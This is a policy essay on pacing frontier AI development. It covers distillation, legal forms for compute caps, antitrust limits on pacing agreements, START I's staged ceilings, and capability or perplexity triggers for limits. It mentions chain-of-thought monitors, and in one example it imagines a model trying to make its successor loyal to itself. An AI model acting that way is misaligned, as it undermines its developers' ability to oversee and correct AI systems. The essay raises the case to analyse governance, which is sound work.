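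American companies' efforts to stop distillation weaken the argument that slowing the leader also slows the follower. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, the lead should grow towards 13 or 14 months, but Chinese progress will depend less on American releases, so an American slowdown will do less to slow China. If they fail, China will remain more dependent on those releases, but the lead will stay shorter. A supporter of unilateral caps therefore can't claim the full benefit of both a long lead and a dependent follower.

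The safeguards are also weakest for coding, where they may matter most. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but when the model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can still see the code and the sequence of actions. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers can train on those records and check the results by running the code. Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, which could also help AI build its successors.

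A schedule that delayed the release of new models might be easier to keep unilaterally than one that capped training. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would have to learn from older models, and the true gap in capabilities might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk avoids calling this pacing, because capabilities inside the American companies would keep growing at full speed. The delay would give the public more time to prepare for each model, but it would not prevent an accident before release.

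Theft complicates all of these estimates. AI Futures Project thinks American companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined government, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when the lead matters most.

But a government may drop a schedule long before its lead runs out. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. Someone who thinks this way has a reason to refuse the first step whether the lead is nine months or thirteen.

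## What holds a schedule in place: law, penalties and matched steps

An official who believes that every month counts will want to drop a schedule as soon as it causes a month's delay. How easily they can do so depends largely on the legal form of the cap. The table lists five forms, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | The company's own managers | Within a day | Criticism, and less trust in the next promise |
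| Agreement between companies | Any member that leaves | Days, or the agreed notice period | The other members stop complying |
| Agency rule | The agency, a court or Congress | Often a year or more for a formal repeal, but a day to stop enforcing | Published reasons, which opponents can usually challenge in court |
| Statute with the numbers in its text | Congress, usually with the president | Months to years | Recorded votes |
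| Treaty | Either government | The notice period, often six months | A formal statement of reasons, and the other side is free too |

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without needing anyone's permission. Appeals for such pledges also have a poor record. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause* that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. No laboratory did, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

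An agency rule is harder to drop because American courts can strike down a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The Transportation Department once ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with large cars, then cancelled the order before the first cars had to comply. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied this test and ruled that the department had not given adequate reasons for the cancellation. A regulator can therefore help protect a cap by publishing the criteria for each step. If the published rule ties an increase to an outside security audit, a later official who skips the audit has to explain why, and a judge can compare the explanation with the rule.

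Courts can also strike down a cap. In February 2026, a Texas federal court threw out merger-filing rules that had been in effect for a year, finding that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily (ACT | The App Association, *M&A Review in the AI Era*, 2026). A regulator that derived a FLOP limit from a vaguely worded statute would risk the same result. Export controls are largely exempt from this kind of review, which helped officials drop the Diffusion Rule with little more than an announcement. The administration also lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in the summer of 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

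A later Congress can repeal a cap set by statute, but repeal needs both houses and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. The slow process that makes a cap hard to enact would therefore also make it hard to repeal. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Their sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). From January, Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House, and Crowell & Moring expects this to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

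A president can still decline to enforce a statute. Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner until 19 January 2025 to sell the app or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. President Trump ordered officials not to enforce it and extended that order several times. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, so a treaty can be quicker to undo than a statute. The advantage of a treaty is that another government is watching whether it is kept and will change its behaviour in response.

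### Why competitors can't simply agree

An agreement between companies should be stronger than separate announcements because the members can check on one another, but it may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, including bare agreements between competitors to restrict output.

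The law firm Holland & Knight applied these tests to pacing in October 2026. It concluded that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction and that the choice of test would decide the case. If the court applied the per se rule, even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save the agreement. The firm thought a court would view companies much more favorably if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable. Companies bound by a shared schedule of compute caps would no longer set their timetables independently.

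Safety might not count in the companies' favour even under the rule of reason. Felstead points to a 1978 case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no dealings with the companies. But the companies would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

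Antitrust law creates a problem for the "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that Gounardes and other state legislators urged on AI companies in September to supplement government action. Felstead observes that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also prove to a court that competitors had made an agreement. Federal courts exempt some restraints that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises, but a statement by five legislators doesn't provide state authorisation or supervision.

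Developers could reduce the risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test the models and order pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct pact. It is still vulnerable, because one company's failed test would make its competitors stop work.

Other antitrust lawyers are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and qualify as "ancillary restraints", restrictions that serve a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* also reports the view of John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect.

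Existing safe harbours offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act mainly helps companies that do research together, whereas a cap limits what each company does on its own. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that the agencies' 2000 guidelines presumed a research venture was lawful if at least three comparable independent efforts remained outside it. That condition would be hard for a pacing pact to meet, since a pact works best when no comparable developer stays outside. The agencies have since withdrawn the guidelines and, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), asked for ideas for a replacement in February 2026.

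*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption by early October. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called the request "moat-digging" because he suspects that large companies want protection from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the Justice Department was more open and considering new guidance. But guidance controls only what the federal agencies do. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, and the states oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

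A statute would largely solve the problem, because companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

### Features that help in any form

Each step should take effect unless someone acts to stop it. By contrast, the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would let opponents end its audit requirements for large developers just by waiting. The requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A staged cap also needs a rule for what happens after its final step. If the final limit covers 2029 and nothing extends it, every limit disappears on 1 January 2030, when developers may have a large stock of unused chips.

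A notice period can remove much of the gain from leaving. In the earlier example, the leading developer gets 75 by exceeding its limit after its rival has ordered hardware for a small run, compared with 60 for keeping its promise. If the leader has to give a year's notice, the rival can order for a large run and the leader gets only 40, so it does better by staying. Six months' notice would not help if hardware takes a year to arrive, so the notice period should be at least as long as competitors need to respond.

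Anyone who changes the schedule should have to publish the reasons. Observers can then compare the explanation with the evidence instead of assuming that the change is a response to a hidden accident, though a bad explanation may confirm their suspicions.

A developer pays a deposit in advance and loses the money if it exceeds the cap. In the example, the leader gains 15 by breaking its promise and loses 20 at the next step. If it gives the next step half the weight of the present one, that loss counts for only 10, so a deposit of more than 5 would make keeping the promise the better choice. At the last step there is no future loss, so the deposit has to exceed 15.

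A fine can have the same effect, but a government may have to win a lawsuit before it can collect, and the amount may be too small. The draft act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. That is most of a year's revenue for a company just above the bill's $500 million threshold. A company with revenue of $50 billion would lose less than 1% of it and might treat the fine as a fee for breaking the cap. A deposit that grew with the size of the training run would be harder to ignore.

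Someone must also decide whether a company has broken the limit. An independent body is most credible when it applies the caps without setting them, because a company that reaches a cap then has less reason to accuse it of favouritism. In July the administration considered an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, according to Lau and colleagues. A body with close ties to the industry would face more suspicion if it could both set the caps and measure compliance. The auditors in the draft act could not set caps, but the companies they audit would hire them, which creates a different conflict of interest.

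### START I: a treaty with interim ceilings

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) combined several of these features. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It took effect on 5 December 1994, after Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined as successors. The *START I Treaty* limited each side's deployed long-range missiles, heavy bombers and the warheads attributed to them, and lowered the limits in three steps. The table also gives both sides' totals from the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001), whose 2001 figures are projections.

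| Date | Missiles and bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, December 1994: United States | 1,838 | 8,824 |
| Actual, December 1994: former Soviet Union | 1,956 | 9,568 |
| Ceiling from 5 December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| Ceiling from 5 December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| Ceiling from 5 December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| Projected, December 2001: United States | 1,238 | 5,949 |
| Projected, December 2001: former Soviet Union | 1,140 | 5,520 |

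Each ceiling applied automatically on its date "and thereafter". Either side could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it had to give six months' notice and describe those events. A joint commission handled disputes over compliance, but it could not act as a neutral judge because its members were the parties themselves.

Inspectors first checked whether each side had declared its weapons accurately. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these baseline inspections covered 72 facilities in the former Soviet Union and 35 in the United States, and the treaty provided for 12 types of on-site inspection. Each side also had to send the other regular data and notify it of changes.

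Both sides met the final deadline with nearly matching figures. Russia declared 1,136 missiles and bombers and 5,518 warheads in a statement published by the Acronym Institute, slightly fewer than the American projection. In 2010 the State Department found that Russia had complied with the central limits for the treaty's whole 15-year term, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. The two sides still disagreed about how to check the numbers. In a 2005 report, the United States had complained that Russia refused to permit measurements of missile canisters and that inspectors could not establish whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limits, The Washington Times (2010) reported. Russia also had complaints about American compliance, and some disputes remained unresolved when the treaty expired in December 2009.

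The treaty's first ceiling required very little. When the treaty took effect, both sides already had fewer than 2,100 missiles and bombers, and the American warhead total was also below the first limit. Only the former Soviet side still had to cut, by 418 warheads. The final step looks more demanding. The United States finished 51 warheads below its overall limit, and the State Department projected that the former Soviet side would have exactly 4,900 missile warheads, the maximum allowed. Countries that stop so close to a limit have probably adjusted their plans to meet it.

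Later treaties were less successful. START II would have lowered the limit to 3,500 warheads, but it never took effect, largely because of disagreements over American missile defences, according to Bleek's *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions*. New START took effect in 2011. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In 2023 it also stopped sharing the required data, while claiming to respect the limits. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) said this made compliance harder to verify. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

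### How matched steps limit the damage

START I gave both sides the same ceilings on the same dates. If it had required the whole reduction on one day and only the United States had complied, the United States would have had 6,000 warheads against the former Soviet side's 9,568. With interim ceilings, it could have discovered the other side's noncompliance in 1997, when obeying the first limit would have left it at most 418 warheads behind.

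A schedule for AI could work the same way. Two developers, or two governments, would take each step only after confirming that the other had completed the previous one. Suppose the leader in the earlier example divides its restraint into eight equal steps and the payoffs divide evenly.

| | One large step | Eight matched steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gain from cheating once | 15 | 1.9 |
| Leader's loss if only the rival cheats | 20 | 2.5 |
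| Deposit needed to protect the last step | More than 15 | More than 1.9 |

If the leader cheats at the first step, it gains 1.9 but loses 2.5 at each of the seven remaining steps, or 17.5 in total. Matched steps make the necessary deposit much smaller, although the temptation to cheat at the end remains. Once a deposit deters cheating at the last step, neither side has to break the earlier steps in anticipation of it.

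This works only if each side notices cheating quickly. If discovery takes three steps, a cheater gains 5.6 before the other side responds, and the deposit has to be three times as large. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a similar US standard, under which a treaty is effectively verifiable if the United States can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The payoffs also may not divide evenly across steps, because a single step could allow a model with a decisive new capability.

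Each side should be able to stop complying early without a mistake ending the agreement. If one developer trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP despite a cap of 10^27, the schedule could let the other carry out one training run of the same size and then restore the limit for both. A right to abandon every limit at once would be a stronger threat, but a single false alarm could then restart the race.

### Why warheads are easier to count

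START I assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, and inspectors could check that a particular missile carried no more than that without having to find every warhead. The two sides accepted the agreed numbers because both could check them, even though they could be quite inaccurate. The treaty counted most American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as carrying ten warheads each, although it allowed them to carry 20. In 2009 the United States reported more than 5,900 warheads under START I's rules, while the Pentagon put the number actually deployed below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

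They could do so because missile silos, submarines and bombers are large and hard to disguise. The treaty counted a new silo once workers had poured its concrete or 12 months after they started digging, whichever came first. Computation leaves no such object behind. The same chips can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, and afterwards an inspector has only records of what they did.

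A regulator could copy START I, which assigned each missile an agreed number of warheads, by assigning each data centre the largest amount of training it could perform. A site with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 10^27 FLOP in 16 weeks at full speed, so the regulator would count that amount whatever the chips were doing. This would be easier to check, but a company that used its chips mostly to serve customers would be counted as training enormous models. Better algorithms can also make a fixed number of operations three times as effective each year, whereas a fixed number of warheads does not become more destructive at that rate.

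### The danger of binding the wrong number

A strong legal form is a disadvantage if the cap is wrong, because Congress would be as slow to correct a mistaken limit as to repeal a good one. Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to sixtyfold, so a treaty signed in 2026 might set limits for 2029 that prove far too loose or pointlessly strict. This uncertainty is also the best defence of the three-year expiry in the draft AI act, since nobody can be sure which duties will make sense in 2029.

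The United States had similar reasons for wanting a looser nuclear treaty in 2002. It wanted to be able to reduce its forces at its own pace and return warheads to service if conditions changed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*. The resulting Moscow Treaty set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads for the end of 2012, with no interim ceilings, and let either side leave on three months' notice.

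The objection is strong against fixing caps for distant years in a treaty or statute, but weaker against fixing the notice period, the deposit and the body that measures compliance, because none of these depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress. A law could make those three features hard to change and leave later caps to a formula or an agreed amendment procedure. The added flexibility would also make the caps easier to loosen, since developers will press hard to relax a strict cap and have little reason to complain about a loose one.

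The United States got below 2,200 warheads by 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline, despite the treaty's loose terms. But President Bush had announced that reduction in November 2001, before the treaty existed. AI developers want more compute, so a cap that let each of them choose its own pace would mostly restrain those that already intended to slow down.

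## Fixed dates or conditions: what should trigger the next step

A regulator worried about writing the wrong number into law can tie each change in the cap to a condition instead of a date. In the illustrative schedule, the limit rises to 2 × 10^27 FLOP on 1 January 2029 whatever has happened by then. That is too early if developers still cannot monitor their models properly, and later than necessary if they solved the problem in 2027. A conditional step can avoid both mistakes, but someone has to decide when developers have met the condition, and people may suspect hidden motives behind that decision, just as they would with an unscheduled cap.

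### Why risk does not follow the calendar

Many conditions for AI take the form of an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes this as a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure customers could not easily get that help from it.

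Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can both agree to this rule, but they could not agree on a dated schedule, because the right dates depend on the forecast they disagree about. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks built on if-then commitments by 2024. Anthropic's old pledge to pause was one such commitment, and the company dropped it as the condition came close to being met, so a well-chosen condition is not enough to make a promise believable.

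Capabilities can also improve abruptly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year when an upgrade to one model produced groundbreaking results. Answers to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. A cap with annual steps would not have changed in response until the following January.

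The same episode shows a weakness of if-then commitments, which is that nobody can write a condition about a capability nobody has thought of. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further new abilities soon, but the company does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is an argument for conditions based on a general measure of how advanced a model is, which would apply even when its particular dangers are unknown.

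### Amodei's waiting period and thresholds

Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. If he is right, reaching a set date is weak evidence of safety, because developers can do a lot of safety work in twelve months or very little. He therefore proposes legislation that would tie the pace of development to what developers have built and how well they can control it.

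Amodei suggests a waiting period for frontier models that are much more capable than earlier ones. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could use such a model for safety work but not to advance the next generation, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI. He wants to keep AI from improving itself so fast that it ends up "accelerating out of control", as The Straits Times quotes him. The rule combines a condition with a fixed period, since the wait starts when such a model arrives and lasts a set number of days unless the agency extends it.

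A fixed wait is more restrictive when progress is fast. Suppose a developer needs its latest model's help to start on the next one, but must wait 90 days before using it. If a generation would otherwise take 12 months, it now takes 15. If AI assistance has cut the original 12 months to three, the wait doubles the time to six. In practice the effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

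Counting 90 days is easy, but regulators would still have to judge which models are "much more capable" and which work counts as safety research. A developer could also split a large improvement into several small ones and claim that none triggered the wait.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version leaves these decisions to the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes Anthropic for drawing its own line between capabilities research and safety research. It also objects that outsiders never saw the original start date of the training run Anthropic moved from November to January, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. These objections would be weaker against Amodei's proposed law, which would give outside evaluators access to every frontier company.

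Amodei also wants an agency to have the power to block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to caps on computing power and proposes no threshold values. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the same blocking power but does not mention compute caps, so the preference may be less prominent in his essay than Diario TI's summary suggests.

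A trigger based on capability would be consistent with Anthropic's earlier position. In June it published a regulatory framework for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted to eventually replace the compute criterion with a measure of capability, because it expected dangerous models to need less compute over time, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

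### OpenAI's limits on perplexity

Pachocki proposed basing such thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki associates falling scores with new abilities. The middle column of the table converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, assuming natural logarithms.

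| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, with others to follow, and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone", as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes him. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down.

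The "evolving limits" that OpenAI proposed on 30 November follow the same idea, though they could also change as human capabilities grew. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the test for the first should focus on whether people can monitor the models.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits because a limit of 0.75 still applies if a new algorithm lets a developer reach that score with a tenth of the operations. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considered perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

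But perplexity mainly tracks pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The progress between them came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they test on different texts and divide words into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief says the scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An outside tester could reduce the problem by running every model on the same unpublished text and scoring the results per character instead of per token. Diario TI notes that OpenAI calculates its current figures from internal code,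 so nobody else can verify them.

Pachocki acknowledges that no model can predict a text perfectly and that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. Near that minimum, he expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence. A schedule that lowered the limit by 0.05 at each step could therefore allow more dangerous jumps towards the end.

An outsider could settle whether a model had crossed the limit by running an agreed test, but the milestone that would let developers continue is much vaguer. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI concedes that interpreting its standards "will inevitably require some degree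 of judgment". Developers could therefore argue indefinitely about when they might resume.

### The case for fixed numbers

Rules that depend on judgement give officials room for favouritism. AI Futures Project makes this point in defence of compute rules, which apply equally to every frontier company and so are hard for a government to use against one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a forbidden training run, but investigators could compare its compute use with the permitted amount. A risk assessor who exaggerates the danger from one company's models can defend the estimate as a professional opinion, and nobody can prove bias.

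The argument is strong once the number is set but weaker while officials are choosing it, because they can pick a FLOP limit that restricts only the largest developer's next training run. A percentage rule can also affect companies unequally. A requirement to use 70% of compute to serve customers would barely affect a company that already does so, but a laboratory with few customers might have to leave most of its chips idle. Publishing the number years ahead reduces this danger, because officials know less about which developer will lead when the limit takes effect.

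AI Futures Project suggests four options for pacing the American frontier, in roughly increasing order of difficulty.

| Option | Rule | What a regulator must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | For example, all compute serves outside customers | That nobody is improving frontier models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company uses its compute |
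| Older models for research | AI may help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk cap | For example, less than 1% existential risk per company per month | How dangerous each company's work is |

The group treats the pause as a stopgap and would use either the compute floors or the nine-month rule, but not both. The floors would leave 5% of a company's compute for capabilities research. To prevent companies from using the customer share to train models indirectly, the group would have them agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

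Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would by default have to publish the code and results produced with compute set aside under the safety floor. A company that used this compute to build stronger models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The group would therefore allow some exceptions and begin with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the floor to 25% once the arrangement worked.

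AI Futures Project wants the government to measure frontier capabilities, for instance with an index that combines many benchmarks, and to adjust these percentage floors as capabilities change. The adjustment would be automatic if the law stated in advance how far the floor would rise at each level of the index. If officials instead chose the new floor after seeing the index, companies would again suspect them of favouring someone.

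The group argues for compute rules but ranks the risk cap highest if regulators can administer it well. A constant share of compute adds time mostly while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when AI can help more with safety research.

A risk cap also rewards precautions other than slowing down. Suppose a company discovers that a model is trying to make its successor loyal to itself. A compute floor would slow the company but give it no new reason to withdraw the model. Under a risk cap, leaving the model in use could push the company over its limit. The cap would also let companies advance faster when they had strong evidence of safety.

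The suggested limit is still extremely high by the standards of other industries. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% after 17 months. AI Futures Project compares the limit with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group proposes 1% because it estimates a 75% risk at full speed and doubts that the United States could reduce the risk far below 40% while staying ahead of China.

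Nobody can test such estimates against a record of past catastrophes. The group proposes averaging several independent assessors' judgements, which would limit the influence of one biased assessor but would not correct an error they all shared. It also expects companies to press the assessors for favourable findings and worries that a badly run risk cap could displace rules that are harder to game. thezvi has a similar worry about risk reports and doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would struggle to game.

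### A speed limit for a developer that knows more

Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, and they bear only part of the harm if something goes wrong. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should limit such a developer. In its mathematical model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits.

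The regulator announces an upper limit for each date. The firm may choose any level up to the limit without penalty but faces an infinite penalty for exceeding it:

penalty at date *t* = 0 if level ≤ limit, and infinite otherwise

The limits can rise or stay the same but never fall. They form an adaptive speed limit because each one may depend on what the regulator has learned by that date, given how far the firm has scaled the technology and how much time has passed. The regulator finds the limits by working out what path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

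The regulator doesn't know what the firm might learn or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's. According to the main theorem, no system of limits or taxes gives society a better worst-case result across these unknowns than the adaptive speed limit.

A simple example conveys some of the intuition behind the proof. Suppose society gains 10 from expanding a good technology and loses 10 from expanding a dangerous one. The firm receives the full gain but bears only half of the loss, so it gains 10 or loses 5. Ignoring anything people may learn later, society should expand if the technology has more than a 50% chance of being good, but the firm will want to expand at anything above 33%. If the firm stops below the limit, it must think the chance is below 33%, so society would want it to stop too.

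The regulator can therefore leave the firm alone whenever the firm goes slower than allowed. It also doesn't need the firm's private forecasts, because it sets the limit from its own information. For an AI cap, this information could include the size of the largest training run so far and what independent tests and public incidents revealed about the resulting model. The regulator would not have to rely much on the developer's opinions, but it would still have to verify how far the developer had scaled.

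The result assumes that the technology is either good or dangerous, and that scaling it up makes a good technology better and a dangerous one worse. It also assumes that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the firm's payoff rises and falls with society's, but with relatively less weight on harm or more on gain. This excludes a firm that holds back for an unrelated reason, such as keeping prices high. The model also contains only one firm, with no foreign rival to overtake it.

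A second theorem shows that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only mechanism that gives this guarantee against both unknowns and is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never finds a better way to continue. The regulator would therefore keep to the policy without a law or treaty to bind it. But this holds for one regulator whose aims stay the same. Time consistency would not have stopped Trump's officials from dropping Biden's chip caps, because they disagreed with the policy's aims.

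In the model, if nobody learns anything and the danger never changes, the best limit stays the same, so the passage of time alone is no reason to raise it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to let people find ways to make a dangerous technology safe. If these discoveries came at a predictable rate, the limit could rise on dates published in advance. Fixed dates are therefore easiest to defend when safety work progresses steadily, and conditions are more useful when one discovery could change how dangerous the technology is.

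Adaptive limits are a disadvantage for a regulator that wants routine steps to pass without speculation, because each limit depends on the regulator's latest information and an unexpectedly low one suggests bad news. The regulator can reduce the speculation by using only public evidence. If everyone has already seen the test result that delays the next increase, they learn little from the delay.

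### Fixing the date or fixing the risk

A regulator might want to promise both to keep AI risk below a set level and to limit how far development falls behind schedule. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines when a regulator can keep both promises. That depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

Gan models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory's total compute doubles every six months. Half of it goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers.

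A rule that fixes these shares also fixes the dates on which new capabilities arrive, because the speed of development depends on the compute devoted to it. Under the 70% and 25% floors, the capabilities share would fall from 50% to 5%. Growth in total compute would return capabilities compute to its original amount after about 20 months. If quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, as in one of Gan's examples, his equations imply that the whole period would last about 33 months instead of 18. The end date would be the same whether safety research succeeded or failed, even though the risk would depend on how well that research went.

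In Gan's model, the slowdown would increase the total danger if safety research were useless. Gan separates the danger of operating a powerful AI system, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far the frontier moves. Spreading the same advance over more months leaves the danger of advancing unchanged and adds months of exposure to systems already in use.

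Under a risk ceiling, the laboratory must slow down whenever it reaches the maximum monthly risk, and it moves the freed compute into safety research. The risk stays fixed, but the delay depends on how quickly the research succeeds.

Gan gives an example of the conflict. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. At the assumed productivity, this would take at least 17 months even if the laboratory put all its compute into safety. The deadline is month 30, after 18 months at full speed and a year in which a rival could catch up. At half the assumed productivity, the safety work alone would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises. To meet the deadline, productivity must be at least 57% of the assumed value, and higher if the laboratory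 reserves any compute for building the models.

A laboratory could satisfy both limits by doing safety research first and developing the models later. Because total compute quadruples in a year, a laboratory that started development a year late could repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. In Gan's scenario, this plan works if safety productivity is at least 21% above a minimum that every rule needs. At that threshold, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. They also lose all of the first two years' value, which companies and voters would probably find hard to accept.

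The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year for a rival to catch up are judgements by AI Futures Project, not forecasts, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit them. The more durable finding is that a regulator cannot guarantee both a date and a level of risk without assuming some minimum success in safety research. If it publishes both, it should also say which takes priority when they conflict. Otherwise officials will have to choose once the conflict arises, when every developer knows what it stands to gain from the decision.

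### Conditions that nobody has to interpret

A clerk could decide whether some conditions for the next step have been met, but others would need an expert panel. The table shows how much judgement each condition still requires once a regulator has written it down.

| Condition for the next step | What settles it | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A date arrives | The calendar | None |
| The latest model finished training nine months ago | Training records | What counts as a new model |
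| A quarter of compute went to published safety research | Compute records and publications | Which exceptions to allow |
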